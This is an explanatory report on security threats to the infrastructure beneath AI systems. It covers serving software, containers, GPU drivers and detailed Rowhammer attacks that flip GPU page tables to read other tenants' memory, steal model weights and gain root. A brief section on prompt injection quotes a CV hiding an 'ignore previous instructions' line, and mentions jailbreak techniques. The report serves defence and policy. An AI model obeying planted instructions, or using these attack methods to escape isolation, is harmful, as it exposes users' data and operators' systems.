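# Attacks on the hardware and infrastructure beneath AI systems, and what they mean for AI policy

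## The layers of an AI system and where each can be attacked

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a model and the machinery that runs it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers produce through training. The machinery is a stack of software and hardware, with a website or app at the top, several kinds of server software below it, then an operating system, and graphics processing units (GPUs) at the bottom. GPUs are processors with their own memory, and most AI models run on them. An attacker can attack the system through the text that goes into the model or through the machinery, where a single flaw may expose every user's conversations or the weights.

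NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An AI system's attack surface can usefully be divided into two layers. The application layer is the prompts, outputs, filters, user permissions and logs that a product's users and developers see and configure. The infrastructure layer is what runs beneath the product, from the serving software down to processors and memory.

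Other schemes use more layers and draw the boundaries in different places. Microsoft distinguishes usage, application and platform, and puts hardware in the platform layer. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, uses four layers and applies the term "infrastructure" mainly to network-facing software, such as model servers. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), on diagnosing faults in AI services, has six layers: infrastructure, platform, toolkit, framework, model and programming interface (API). The toolkit layer, which ordinary web services lack, contains libraries such as NVIDIA's CUDA that give programs direct access to the GPU. That access brings customers' code into contact with some of the most privileged software on the machine.

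### One request on its way down

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot about a late delivery. The application receives the question first. It checks who the user is, adds the company's instructions and perhaps some records from a database, runs a filter and keeps a log. The company trusts it to fetch only records this user is allowed to see. An attacker who defeats those checks gains access to everything the chatbot can reach, which may include other customers' records and any tools the chatbot can operate.

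Many companies then send the request through a gateway, a program that puts several model providers behind one address. The gateway holds API keys, the credentials that software uses to identify itself to a provider and incur charges. If a widely used gateway library contained malicious code, every request would pass through that code, as Yang and colleagues point out. A configuration file left open on the web can reveal both the keys and the layout of the company's internal AI systems. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) lists stolen credentials among the attacks on serving infrastructure, along with "LLMjacking", in which intruders run models at someone else's expense.

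The next layer is the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) traces a request through vLLM, an open-source inference server. A network-facing process receives the request and checks its API key, but only if the operator has configured one. It splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with. A scheduler then combines many users' tokens into one batch, because a GPU works most efficiently on large blocks of numbers. In one example, three requests of 3, 5 and 12 tokens arrive when each pass is limited to 10 tokens. The scheduler takes 3, 5 and 2 tokens in the first pass. In the second, it takes 8 of the third request's remaining 10 tokens, while the model begins to answer the first two requests.

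According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, each GPU has its own worker process, which sits behind the scheduler, loads the weights and manages the GPU's memory. Part of that memory is the KV cache, which stores the intermediate results of every open conversation so that the model doesn't have to reread the text for each new word. The server manages this cache for all requests together, so different people's conversations pass through the same calculation, and one program's bookkeeping keeps them apart. An intruder who finds an inference server without a login check can gain much more than conversations. Yang and colleagues list expensive computing time, the chance to copy or tamper with models and, in workflow tools that can execute code, control of the host computer.

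Operators often run the inference server in a container, a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from others on the same machine. All the containers rely on one shared kernel, the core of the operating system, to keep them separate. A hypervisor works one level lower, dividing a physical machine into virtual machines that each have their own operating system. Cloud providers use both methods to put several customers, or tenants, on the same hardware. An intruder in a container will usually try privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a machine than they were given. The goal is root, the account with full control of the operating system. An intruder with root on the host can access the files and memory of every container there, and one who breaks through the hypervisor can do the same for every virtual machine.

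The GPU driver is the privileged software on the host that controls the GPU and keeps its users separate. A container that needs the GPU has to send commands to the driver, so code with extensive control over the machine takes input directly from tenants' programs. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a March 2026 survey by the security company Trend Micro, groups drivers with other GPU software and AI hardware. Most of the flaws in that category corrupt memory, which can lead to privilege escalation and container escape.

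At the lowest layer, the GPU's memory holds both the model's weights and its users' conversations. In an example from vLLM, a model with 405 billion parameters has roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, or about 50 gigabytes on each of sixteen GPUs. An attacker who can read this memory can steal the model or read users' conversations, and one who can write to it can change what the model does without altering a prompt. In *Navigating the Threat Landscape for Cloud-Based GPUs*, Huq, Lin and colleagues rated ten kinds of attack on GPUs. They judged snooping between virtual machines moderately likely, with severe consequences for AI, and cryptocurrency-mining malware very likely but mainly a drain on resources. These ratings are based on the judgement of specialists at Trend Micro, not on counts of incidents.

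### Attacks through text and flaws in the machinery

Some attacks need no software flaw. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The attack can work because a language model takes in instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token, with no built-in distinction between the two.

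The post's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the field's contents strictly as data. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it. The user might ask a forbidden question in the past tense or give the model a role to play. Lee cites a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that found Anthropic's Claude models most vulnerable to the past-tense version.

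A flaw in the machinery affects particular versions of a particular product. Once someone reports it, the vendor can usually write a patch, although a defect in a chip may allow only a workaround. The flaw can also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software and hardware flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, designated organisations assign these numbers within a declared scope, which for a vendor is often its own products. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers suit flaws in frameworks and applications. It says a model's statistical tendencies, such as memorising data or giving way to adversarial input, fall outside the CVE definition, and that developers should address them when designing the application.

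In practice the border is less clear. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes a record from the catalogue about prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists ranges of affected versions, as it would for any other bug. Vendors also differ on what they accept as a vulnerability. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that policies treated prompt injection as in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27% of the time.

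The catalogue also has a gap in its coverage of hosted services. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. A flaw that a provider repairs in its own data centre may therefore leave no public entry, so CVE counts are a better guide to software that customers install than to services they call over the internet.

### How several users share one GPU

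Kubernetes, which many operators use to assign containers to machines, allocates whole GPUs by default, according to its documentation on *GPU allocation*. This can be wasteful. A speech-recognition model may need only 10 gigabytes of memory, and NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports that utilisation of a GPU reserved for such a model is often 0 to 10%. Operators therefore have a reason to share GPUs, and the sharing method they choose determines how users are isolated from one another.

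In time-slicing, the simplest method, programs take turns on the whole GPU, much as they do on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) states that there is no memory or fault isolation between the sharers. In practice, according to Kubernetes, all the containers draw on the same GPU memory, and one that takes more than expected can affect the rest. A program still cannot simply read its neighbour's data, because the driver gives each process its own set of memory addresses. The sharers' privacy depends on this arrangement.

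NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs share a GPU at the same time. Each has a fully isolated address space, but a fatal fault in one can force others to exit. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example of four programs on three GPUs. Program A runs on the first GPU, B on the first and second, C on the second and D on the third. If A causes a fatal fault, B and C also have to exit, even though C never shared a GPU with A. D keeps running. MPS normally serves programs that belong to one user account. An operator can open it to several accounts, but this removes the isolation between users.

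Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU in hardware into up to seven partitions. NVIDIA says each partition has its own path through the entire memory system, including the cache banks and memory controllers, so one client cannot disturb another's work. The drawback is that a busy partition cannot use an idle one's resources. In NVIDIA's test with a voice assistant, MIG handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU and time-slicing about 0.76. The company recommends MIG for production and time-slicing for development, and Microsoft gives its cloud customers similar advice. Both companies base their recommendations on stability and performance, not on tests against a hostile user on the same GPU.

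Virtual machines can also share a card. In an older comparison for its A100 GPU, NVIDIA described a method in which up to ten virtual machines take turns using the GPU. They have separate address spaces, and a hardware unit restricts which memory the GPU can reach for each machine. The remaining option is to give one tenant the whole card, which removes co-tenants (other customers on the same hardware) from the GPU while the tenant is using it. Co-tenants may still share the rest of the host and its network, and someone else will get the card afterwards.

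### Who operates each layer

A company that runs its own data centre owns the whole stack, as Microsoft puts it, and has to secure all of it. If it rents GPUs from a cloud provider or calls someone else's model through an API, other firms own the lower layers and have to secure them.

| Layer | Own machines | Rented GPUs | Model through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and gateway | Company | Company | Company |
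| Inference server and weights | Company | Company | Provider |
| Containers and operating system | Company | Company | Provider |
| GPU driver | Company | Company, cloud or both | Provider |
| Hypervisor, if there is one | Company | Cloud | Provider or its cloud |
| GPU, memory and firmware | Company | Cloud | Provider or its cloud |

Who maintains the GPU driver depends on the service. A virtual machine with a GPU to itself runs its own driver, which the customer has to keep up to date. Where virtual machines share a card, the cloud provider runs one part of the driver on the host and the customer runs another inside the virtual machine. Customers of managed services don't have to maintain the driver, but they also can't check how well it is maintained. For example, Ubicloud, the cloud company Yucesoy and Li write for, gives customers an address for their prompts and chooses which vLLM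 server handles each one.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes how to divide responsibility for the security of AI systems. In one example, a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and extracts personal data from a connected database. The model's provider is responsible for how easily the model can be manipulated, and the application's developer for the missing access controls. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding what data it could reach, and the cloud or platform provider for the isolation between tenants that should contain the damage. For the computing infrastructure beneath a platform service, CoSAI makes the cloud provider accountable and marks the end user or organisation as "Not Involved".

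Most organisations that use AI through an API see only the application layer, and the rules they write for themselves tend to cover what they can see. An application-layer policy is an organisational or legal rule that governs who uses an AI system, what they use it for, and which inputs and outputs are allowed. The claim to test is that security research and attackers are moving to lower layers while policy stays at the application layer.

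Some early evidence supports the first half. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), which presents a tool for finding faults in vLLM and a similar server, calls inference engines a "first-order security surface". Trend Micro counted 3,127 CVEs in GPUs and AI hardware, 51.4% of its total, though its categories overlap. But on another page about the same survey, Trend Micro describes a shift from infrastructure to application-layer vulnerabilities as attackers follow AI into everyday use.

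## Bit flips in GPU memory: how Rowhammer breaks the separation between users

A time-sliced GPU keeps programs apart by giving them separate addresses, using records that the driver stores in the GPU's own memory. A program that could alter these records could reach everyone else's data. In 2026, three research groups showed that an ordinary GPU program can alter them with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows.

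The attacker must already be able to run code on the GPU, such as a customer who rents a share of a card or someone with an unprivileged account on a workstation. A person who can only send prompts to a chatbot doesn't have that access. But the attack involves no prompts or outputs, so the chatbot's filters and logs cannot stop or record it.

### How reading memory can change it

Computers and GPUs keep their working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read one number, the memory chip has to open the whole row that contains it and copy the row into a buffer. Each bank has only one buffer, so a program that alternates between two rows in the same bank makes the chip reopen a row for every read.

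The charge leaks away over time, so the memory controller refreshes every row at regular intervals to restore the charge before data is lost. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured the timing on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a kind of DRAM made for graphics cards. The controller sent a refresh command every 1,407 nanoseconds. Each command covered some of the rows, and refreshing all of them took about 23 milliseconds.

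Opening a row makes nearby rows leak charge slightly faster. If a program opens the same row enough times before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The program only reads its own data, so the usual checks on who may write where don't prevent the flip. Researchers described the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014, and it has since become easier to cause. In tests, the number of openings needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

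Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), a circuit inside the memory chip that tracks frequently opened rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. TRR can track only a limited number of rows at once, so attackers also open many decoy rows in the same bank. If the decoys fill the tracker, the row beside the target goes untracked and the target gets no extra refresh.

### The first flips on a GPU

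Rowhammer attacks on ordinary processors were about a decade old when Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto first demonstrated one on a separate graphics card. NVIDIA does not publish which addresses belong to which row or bank, so they worked it out by timing, since alternating between two rows of one bank takes longer than reading from a single row. GPU memory also takes about 300 nanoseconds to respond, compared with about 60 for an ordinary processor's memory, so a single thread could open rows only about 100,000 times per refresh cycle. By running many threads in parallel, the researchers got close to the theoretical maximum of 500,000.

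They also had to defeat TRR. They tested patterns with different numbers of rows on a bit they knew to be weak. It flipped consistently with 17 or more rows but never with 16 or fewer, which suggests that TRR on this card tracks at most 16 rows per bank. Their largest pattern opened 24 rows once each between refresh commands, or each row about 16,000 times per refresh cycle. Because the decoy rows took up nearly all of the available openings, the row that mattered got barely enough to flip the weak cells they found, which needed between 12,300 and about 16,000 openings.

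Hammering each of four banks for 30 hours flipped only eight bits on the A6000. The same tests flipped none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. All eight were single flips, which error-correcting code (ECC) can repair using extra stored bits, but the researchers had switched ECC off. They used the flips to wreck the accuracy of image-recognition models by changing one weight. An attacker could damage another user's data this way but could not read it.

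### How one changed entry opens all of a GPU's memory

Page tables are a more valuable target than weights. A GPU program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations using a page table. Each entry in the table links one page, a block of up to 2 megabytes of the program's virtual addresses, to a physical location. The driver writes these tables, and ordinary programs have no permission to change them. A program can read another user's data only if one of its entries leads to that data.

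In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to change an entry in the attacker's own page table on an A6000 GPU. Each entry stores the physical location of a page of memory as a binary number, so flipping one bit shifts that location by a distance that depends on the bit's position. The flips the researchers could use shifted it by between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes.

The attacker first gets the driver to place one of the attacker's page tables on memory with a known weak bit. Hammering the nearby rows then changes an entry in that table, so that one of the attacker's virtual addresses leads to a different part of memory. Next, the attacker gets the driver to place a second page table at that new location. The attacker can then write to the second page table as if it were data, using an address that used to lead to the attacker's own data.

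From then on the attacker needs no more hammering, so one flipped bit is enough if it is in the right place. To read another user's page, the attacker writes that page's physical location into an entry of the second table and reads from the matching virtual address. The attacker can reach any other page in the GPU's memory by changing the entry again.

Much of the research went into getting the page tables into the right places. By default the driver puts them in an area away from users' data, but once that area is full, it takes more space from the pool it uses for data. The researchers found ways to fill the area without running out of memory, and a delay that reveals when the driver has created a new one. They searched six memory banks and found 34 bit flips, nine of them usable. The search took about three hours per usable flip, and the attack took 17 seconds on average.

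The researchers tested this access by trying to steal private keys from another program on the same GPU, which used NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption. Each key stayed in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, whereas copying the entire memory takes more than ten seconds. The attacker therefore had to identify about 100 candidate pages beforehand and read them as soon as the other program started to use memory. This recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. The researchers also copied weights from a language-model server, which is an easier target because the weights stay in memory for as long as the server runs.

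The attack works with time-slicing and also with MPS, because MPS also relies on page tables to keep programs' address spaces separate. MIG's hardware partitions may be safer. The *GPUHammer* paper notes that under MIG, two tenants' data should never be in the same memory bank. Neither paper tested this. GPUBreach also requires unified memory, which moves data automatically between the GPU and the host. Some setups that share a GPU between virtual machines switch this feature off.

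### From the GPU to root on the host

A GPU can read and write the host computer's memory directly. Each entry in the GPU's page tables has a field that indicates whether the entry points to the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who controls the page tables can change this field to make the GPU access the host's memory. The main obstacle is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can access all of the host's memory, including the operating system's kernel.

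Two attacks from other research groups, made public in the same week of April 2026 as GPUBreach, work only if the IOMMU is off. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of their target and obtained about 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the page directory, which records where the page tables are. They flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. On the RTX 3060, they demonstrated that the attack could open a root command line on the host. Many machines run with the IOMMU off. According to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, this is the default in BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts up.

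GPUBreach exploits flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain root access even when the IOMMU is on. The IOMMU restricts the GPU to the areas of host memory that the driver has set aside for communicating with it. One of these areas holds messages from a management processor on the GPU, along with each message's length. Lin and colleagues found that the driver used this length without checking it. By entering a false length, they made the driver copy more data than its buffer could hold.

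The excess overwrote neighbouring data, including an address that the driver would later write to. The researchers could therefore make the driver, which has the kernel's full rights, write a value of their choice to an address of their choice. They used this to overwrite the operating system's record of their own program's identity, changing it to root. The message queue then stopped working and the GPU needed a reset, but the operating system kept running under their control.

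The length check was one of dozens that the researchers found missing, and the flaws were present in driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The route to root also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but only with simulated bit flips, because the researchers observed none from hammering. They also assumed that an attacker could find the kernel's addresses through a side channel, such as information leaked by timing.

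The vulnerability is therefore partly in the hardware and partly in the software. A driver update that checked every value from the GPU would block this route to the host, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory. Without such checks, Rowhammer endangers even a machine with a single user, because any malicious program with access to the GPU could take over the computer.

### Uneven hammering

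The early GPU attacks opened each decoy row about as often as the row next to the target. On ordinary processors, researchers had already obtained far more bit flips by opening the row next to the target much more often than the decoys. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) adapted this method to GPUs.

A GPU makes this difficult because it merges memory requests to save time. Threads run in groups of 32, and if several threads in one group request the same row, the memory controller opens it only once. The researchers found that requests from different groups for different parts of a row remain separate. They think merging also explains GeForge's modest results. Wan and colleagues had designed an uneven pattern, but the GPU probably merged most of its repeated requests.

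The researchers also concluded that TRR probably acts about once every 72 refresh intervals, the gaps between refresh commands. Their earlier work had assumed that it acts in every interval. To test the timing, they took a weak bit they could flip reliably and stretched the hammering pattern over more and more intervals. Most of the lengths that worked were divisors of 72, and the flips stopped being reliable beyond 36 intervals.

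This left much more time to open the row beside the target. The final pattern lasts six intervals. During the first five, it opens that row 40 times, with decoys in between. During the sixth, it opens only decoys, which fill the tracker. Over a full refresh cycle, it opens the row beside the target up to 110,000 times, compared with about 16,000 in GPUHammer.

Lin and colleagues compared the two patterns on four workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks per card for 24 hours each. They also measured how long a complete page-table attack took, including the search for a usable flip.

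| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Attack time with GPUHammer | Attack time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

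The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips than earlier work compares new tests on an A5000 with 2025 tests on a different card, an A6000. On the A5000 alone, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer. On the A6000, its rate was about 150 times GDDRHammer's. Both increases are still very large. GPUThor's rate on the A5000 is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that researchers have reached on ordinary DDR4 memory.

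The attack times matter more to a cloud provider than the number of flips. Finding a usable flip used to be the slow part of the attack and could take most of a day. It now takes less than a minute on all four cards, so an attacker could rent a GPU briefly without already knowing which of its bits flip.

### When error correction fails

ECC was the standard defense against all the attacks before GPUThor. On these cards, it appears to store one extra byte for each 16-byte block of data. ECC can repair a single flipped bit in a block, and it can detect two flips but not repair them. Three flips can produce the same error pattern as a single flip elsewhere in the block. ECC then flips that correct bit, leaving four wrong bits and giving no warning.

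A rough estimate, which does not come from the paper, shows how often two or three flips should land in the same block by chance. The four banks hammered on the A5000 hold a quarter of a gigabyte, or 16,777,216 blocks of 16 bytes. At 377,552 flips per gigabyte they contain about 94,388 flips. If *N* flips fall independently on *M* blocks, and *N* is much smaller than *M*, the expected numbers are:

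- blocks with two flips: *N*² / 2*M* = 94,388² / (2 × 16,777,216) ≈ 265
- blocks with three flips: *N*³ / 6*M*² = 94,388³ / (6 × 16,777,216²) ≈ 0.5

Lin and colleagues found 306 double flips and 2 triple flips on this card. For the A6000, where four banks hold half a gigabyte, the same formula gives about 49 double flips, and they observed 53. The flips seem to cluster a little, but chance accounts for most of the total.

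The formula also shows why ECC worked so well before. Double flips increase with the square of the number of flips, and triple flips with the cube. At GDDRHammer's rate of 758 flips per gigabyte, the estimate is only about 0.2 double flips across all 48 gigabytes of an A6000. At GPUThor's rate on the same card, the estimate is nearly 100 per gigabyte.

The researchers then repeated the attack with ECC switched on. They could do this only on the A6000, which they owned, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't let customers enable ECC. Hammering four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one per hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. Assuming a cloud provider needs about 20 minutes to recover the machine, an attacker could keep it out of service for roughly 5.5 hours a day.

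After each error of this kind, the GPU also retires the affected row and substitutes a spare. Each bank has eight spares, so the ninth error marks the card as defective and makes it eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. The researchers note that dishonest owners could hammer their cards to get free new ones.

ECC also failed to prevent root access. In the same tests, the researchers found one triple bit flip that ECC miscorrected, in a part of a page-table entry useful to an attacker. Because ECC reported a successful repair, the attacker's program kept running, and the researchers could follow the GPUBreach route to root with the IOMMU on.

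Double flips can also give an attacker root access, because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the GPU's programs after an error, and the GPU keeps using the corrupted entry during that time. Ten milliseconds is too short for the GPUBreach route, but if the IOMMU is off, the attacker can write directly to the kernel's memory in less than a millisecond. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable. Finding the right bits took about four days, and the attack then gained control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes.

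The evidence for defeating ECC is narrower than the evidence on flip rates. It comes from one A6000 with no other tenants, and the version that works with the IOMMU on depends on a single triple flip. While measuring errors, the researchers used a special tool to stop the GPU from retiring damaged rows. An ordinary attacker couldn't do that, but according to the paper could either use up the spare rows or run the four-day search, which finds the weak bits of a double or triple flip one at a time so that they never cause an uncorrectable error together.

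### Which GPUs are vulnerable

Most large AI models run on different cards from the ones in these experiments. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, such as the A100, H100 and B200, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of DRAM. No Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM appears to have been published by December 2026. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, and GPUThor found none on the A30, an older data-centre GPU with HBM. None of the Toronto group's three papers tested the H100 or B200.

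HBM is vulnerable in principle. On laboratory test boards, researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 openings, compared with 12,300 for the weakest cells on the A6000. GPUThor's pattern would exceed 20,000 openings several times over if the chip's defences did not stop it. The A100's memory chips also have built-in error correction, which could hide single flips. Lin and colleagues expect this to make attacks harder but not impossible, since several flips in one block could still cause a wrong correction.

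Results also vary among cards with GDDR memory. GPUThor produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, an A10, an L4, an L40, an RTX 4090 or several workstation cards from the later Ada generation. The RTX 3080 and A10 belong to the same Ampere generation as the four vulnerable cards and use closely related processors, so a GPU's generation alone does not determine whether the attack works. The memory chips may have a different version of TRR. Each of these tests covered one gigabyte of memory and used patterns developed for the vulnerable cards.

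A lack of flips is therefore weak evidence that a card is safe. The A6000 seemed nearly resistant in 2025, when 120 hours of hammering produced eight flips. A year later, a better hammering pattern flipped more than 57,000 bits in 96 hours on the same hardware. According to the *GPUBreach* paper, NVIDIA's security notice lists GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected. Those generations include the H100 (Hopper) and the B200 (Blackwell).

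### How vendors and cloud providers responded

The Toronto researchers reported the first bit flips to NVIDIA in January 2025, and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended ECC as the main defence. Its July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), cited the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was true of the attacks known at the time.

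Operators have a reason not to follow this advice. On cards with GDDR6, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. On the three rented cards in the GPUThor tests, customers couldn't turn ECC on, and the researchers informed the provider.

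Researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and then to the cloud companies. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google paid them a $600 bug bounty. NVIDIA received the GPUThor findings on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to keep them confidential until 25 August, when it planned to release a new notice. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA published updated guidance in August.

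ECC and the IOMMU are still worth switching on. ECC repairs nearly all the flips and turns most of the rest into crashes, which operators can notice. The IOMMU blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and the double-flip route to root access. According to The Hacker News, the researchers also advise operators not to share a card between tenants, to restrict untrusted GPU programs and to watch the ECC error counters. A sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal an attack in progress, but the counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

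A lasting solution would have to address the memory itself. Under one proposal, Per-Row Activation Counting, memory chips would count how often each row opens, so attackers would have no tracker to fill with decoy rows. Another would protect page tables with cryptographic checks, so that the GPU would reject a changed entry. These measures would mostly require new hardware. Sooner than that, NVIDIA could change its driver to keep page tables physically apart from users' data, so that no user's program could hammer the rows beside them.

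## Drivers, containers and hypervisors: the software that separates tenants

Rowhammer works only on some memory chips, but a programming error in the GPU driver can give an attacker control of a machine whatever memory its GPU has. GPUBreach already relied on such errors to get from the GPU to the host. In December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud reported that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to break into the data centre that houses the country's national AI computing facility.

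How far an attacker can get with a driver flaw depends on how the operator separates tenants. Containers on the same host share one driver, whereas virtual machines can each have their own.

### Why the driver is a weak point

The kernel limits which memory and files ordinary programs can access, but has no such limits itself. The main part of the GPU driver runs inside the kernel, because it has to control the hardware and manage memory for every program that uses the GPU. An error in this code can therefore expose the whole machine.

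Ordinary programs also have to communicate with the driver. A program that runs a model sends the driver requests to reserve memory or start a calculation, through device files that represent the GPU. The driver has to check every size, address and other value the program puts in these requests. It also has to exchange messages with the GPU's management processor and support many kinds of card. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) recommends NVIDIA's September 2026 updates even to owners of the old GTX 700 series. All this takes a lot of code, any of which may contain mistakes.

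A container without a GPU can use only the kernel's general functions, and operators often block the ones that programs rarely need. But they can't block the GPU driver without taking away the GPU, so a container with a GPU is less isolated than one without.

NVIDIA's May 2026 security bulletin included a typical driver flaw, CVE-2026-24187. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes it as a "use-after-free" error in the Linux driver that could allow privilege escalation. In this type of error, the driver releases a block of memory but later uses it as if it still held the driver's data. In the meantime, an attacker may be able to fill the block with chosen values. If the driver treats one of those values as an address to write to, the attacker can make the driver change data elsewhere in the kernel, as in GPUBreach.

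The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Its attack vector is "local", meaning an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That is a real obstacle on a company's own server, but in a GPU cloud, anyone who rents a container can run code on the host.

### The record of driver flaws

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in regular bulletins. It lists ten CVEs for the October 2023 bulletin. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that the May 2026 bulletin announced fixes for 14 flaws, most rated "high" severity. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws.

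The Japanese news site Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists 98 of the flaws under the driver, 63 rated high and 35 rated medium. They were in the kernel-mode part of the driver, the firmware and other components, and included use-after-free errors, reads and writes outside the permitted memory, and faulty access checks. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the other 16 were in NVIDIA's vGPU software, which divides a card between virtual machines.

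The bulletins show that researchers keep finding serious errors in code that every GPU tenant can reach. But the rise from 14 to 114 flaws in four months is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the driver became, because the total covers both Windows and Linux and includes flaws that can only crash a machine or leak information. NVIDIA may also have searched more thoroughly. Few of these flaws are known to have been used in attacks. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025), a catalogue record for a flaw that lets an attacker access memory outside the normal bounds, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

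### What a virtual machine adds

A virtual machine with a GPU to itself runs its own kernel and driver. An attacker who exploits that driver gains control of the virtual machine's kernel, which a tenant with root access already controls. The attacker would need another flaw to reach other tenants, either in the hypervisor or in the hardware that restricts the GPU to that virtual machine's memory.

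This protection is weaker when virtual machines share a card. The host then runs a privileged program called the Virtual GPU Manager, which handles requests from all of them. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) described a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine make the manager use an uninitialised pointer, a memory address the program had never set. The possible results included running the attacker's code. The worst of the 114 flaws disclosed in September 2026, CVE-2026-47574, was in the Linux version of the same manager and scored 9.9.

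Sharing a card therefore brings back some of the risk that virtual machines are supposed to remove, because every tenant can again send input to privileged software on the host. Many providers run containers inside virtual machines, so an attacker who escapes the container still has to escape the virtual machine.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Besides the driver, a host needs other privileged software to give containers the device files and libraries they need to use a GPU. This is usually the open-source NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found flaws in the toolkit that let a container take over its host.

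The researchers had been studying AI services that run different customers' models in containers on the same GPU, to find out whether one customer could access another's models, prompts or data through the GPU. They began by examining NVIDIA's kernel modules and other software. When they came to the toolkit, they saw so many possible ways to escape from a container that they put the GPU research aside.

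Every container starts from an image, a package of files and settings. When someone starts a GPU container, the toolkit adds a hook, a small program that runs at a set point during start-up. The hook runs on the host with high privileges and mounts the GPU's device files and libraries in the container, so that they appear among the container's own files. The container software applies its final security restrictions only after the hook has finished. As Wiz points out, this means that before important protections are in place, the toolkit performs risky operations on files that an attacker may have supplied.

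The flaw that Wiz reported in September 2024, CVE-2024-0132, involved a gap between checking a file and using it. To support different software versions, the toolkit looked for certain libraries in the image and mounted them elsewhere in the container. It first listed the libraries and resolved their locations to paths inside the container, then mounted them one at a time without checking the paths again.

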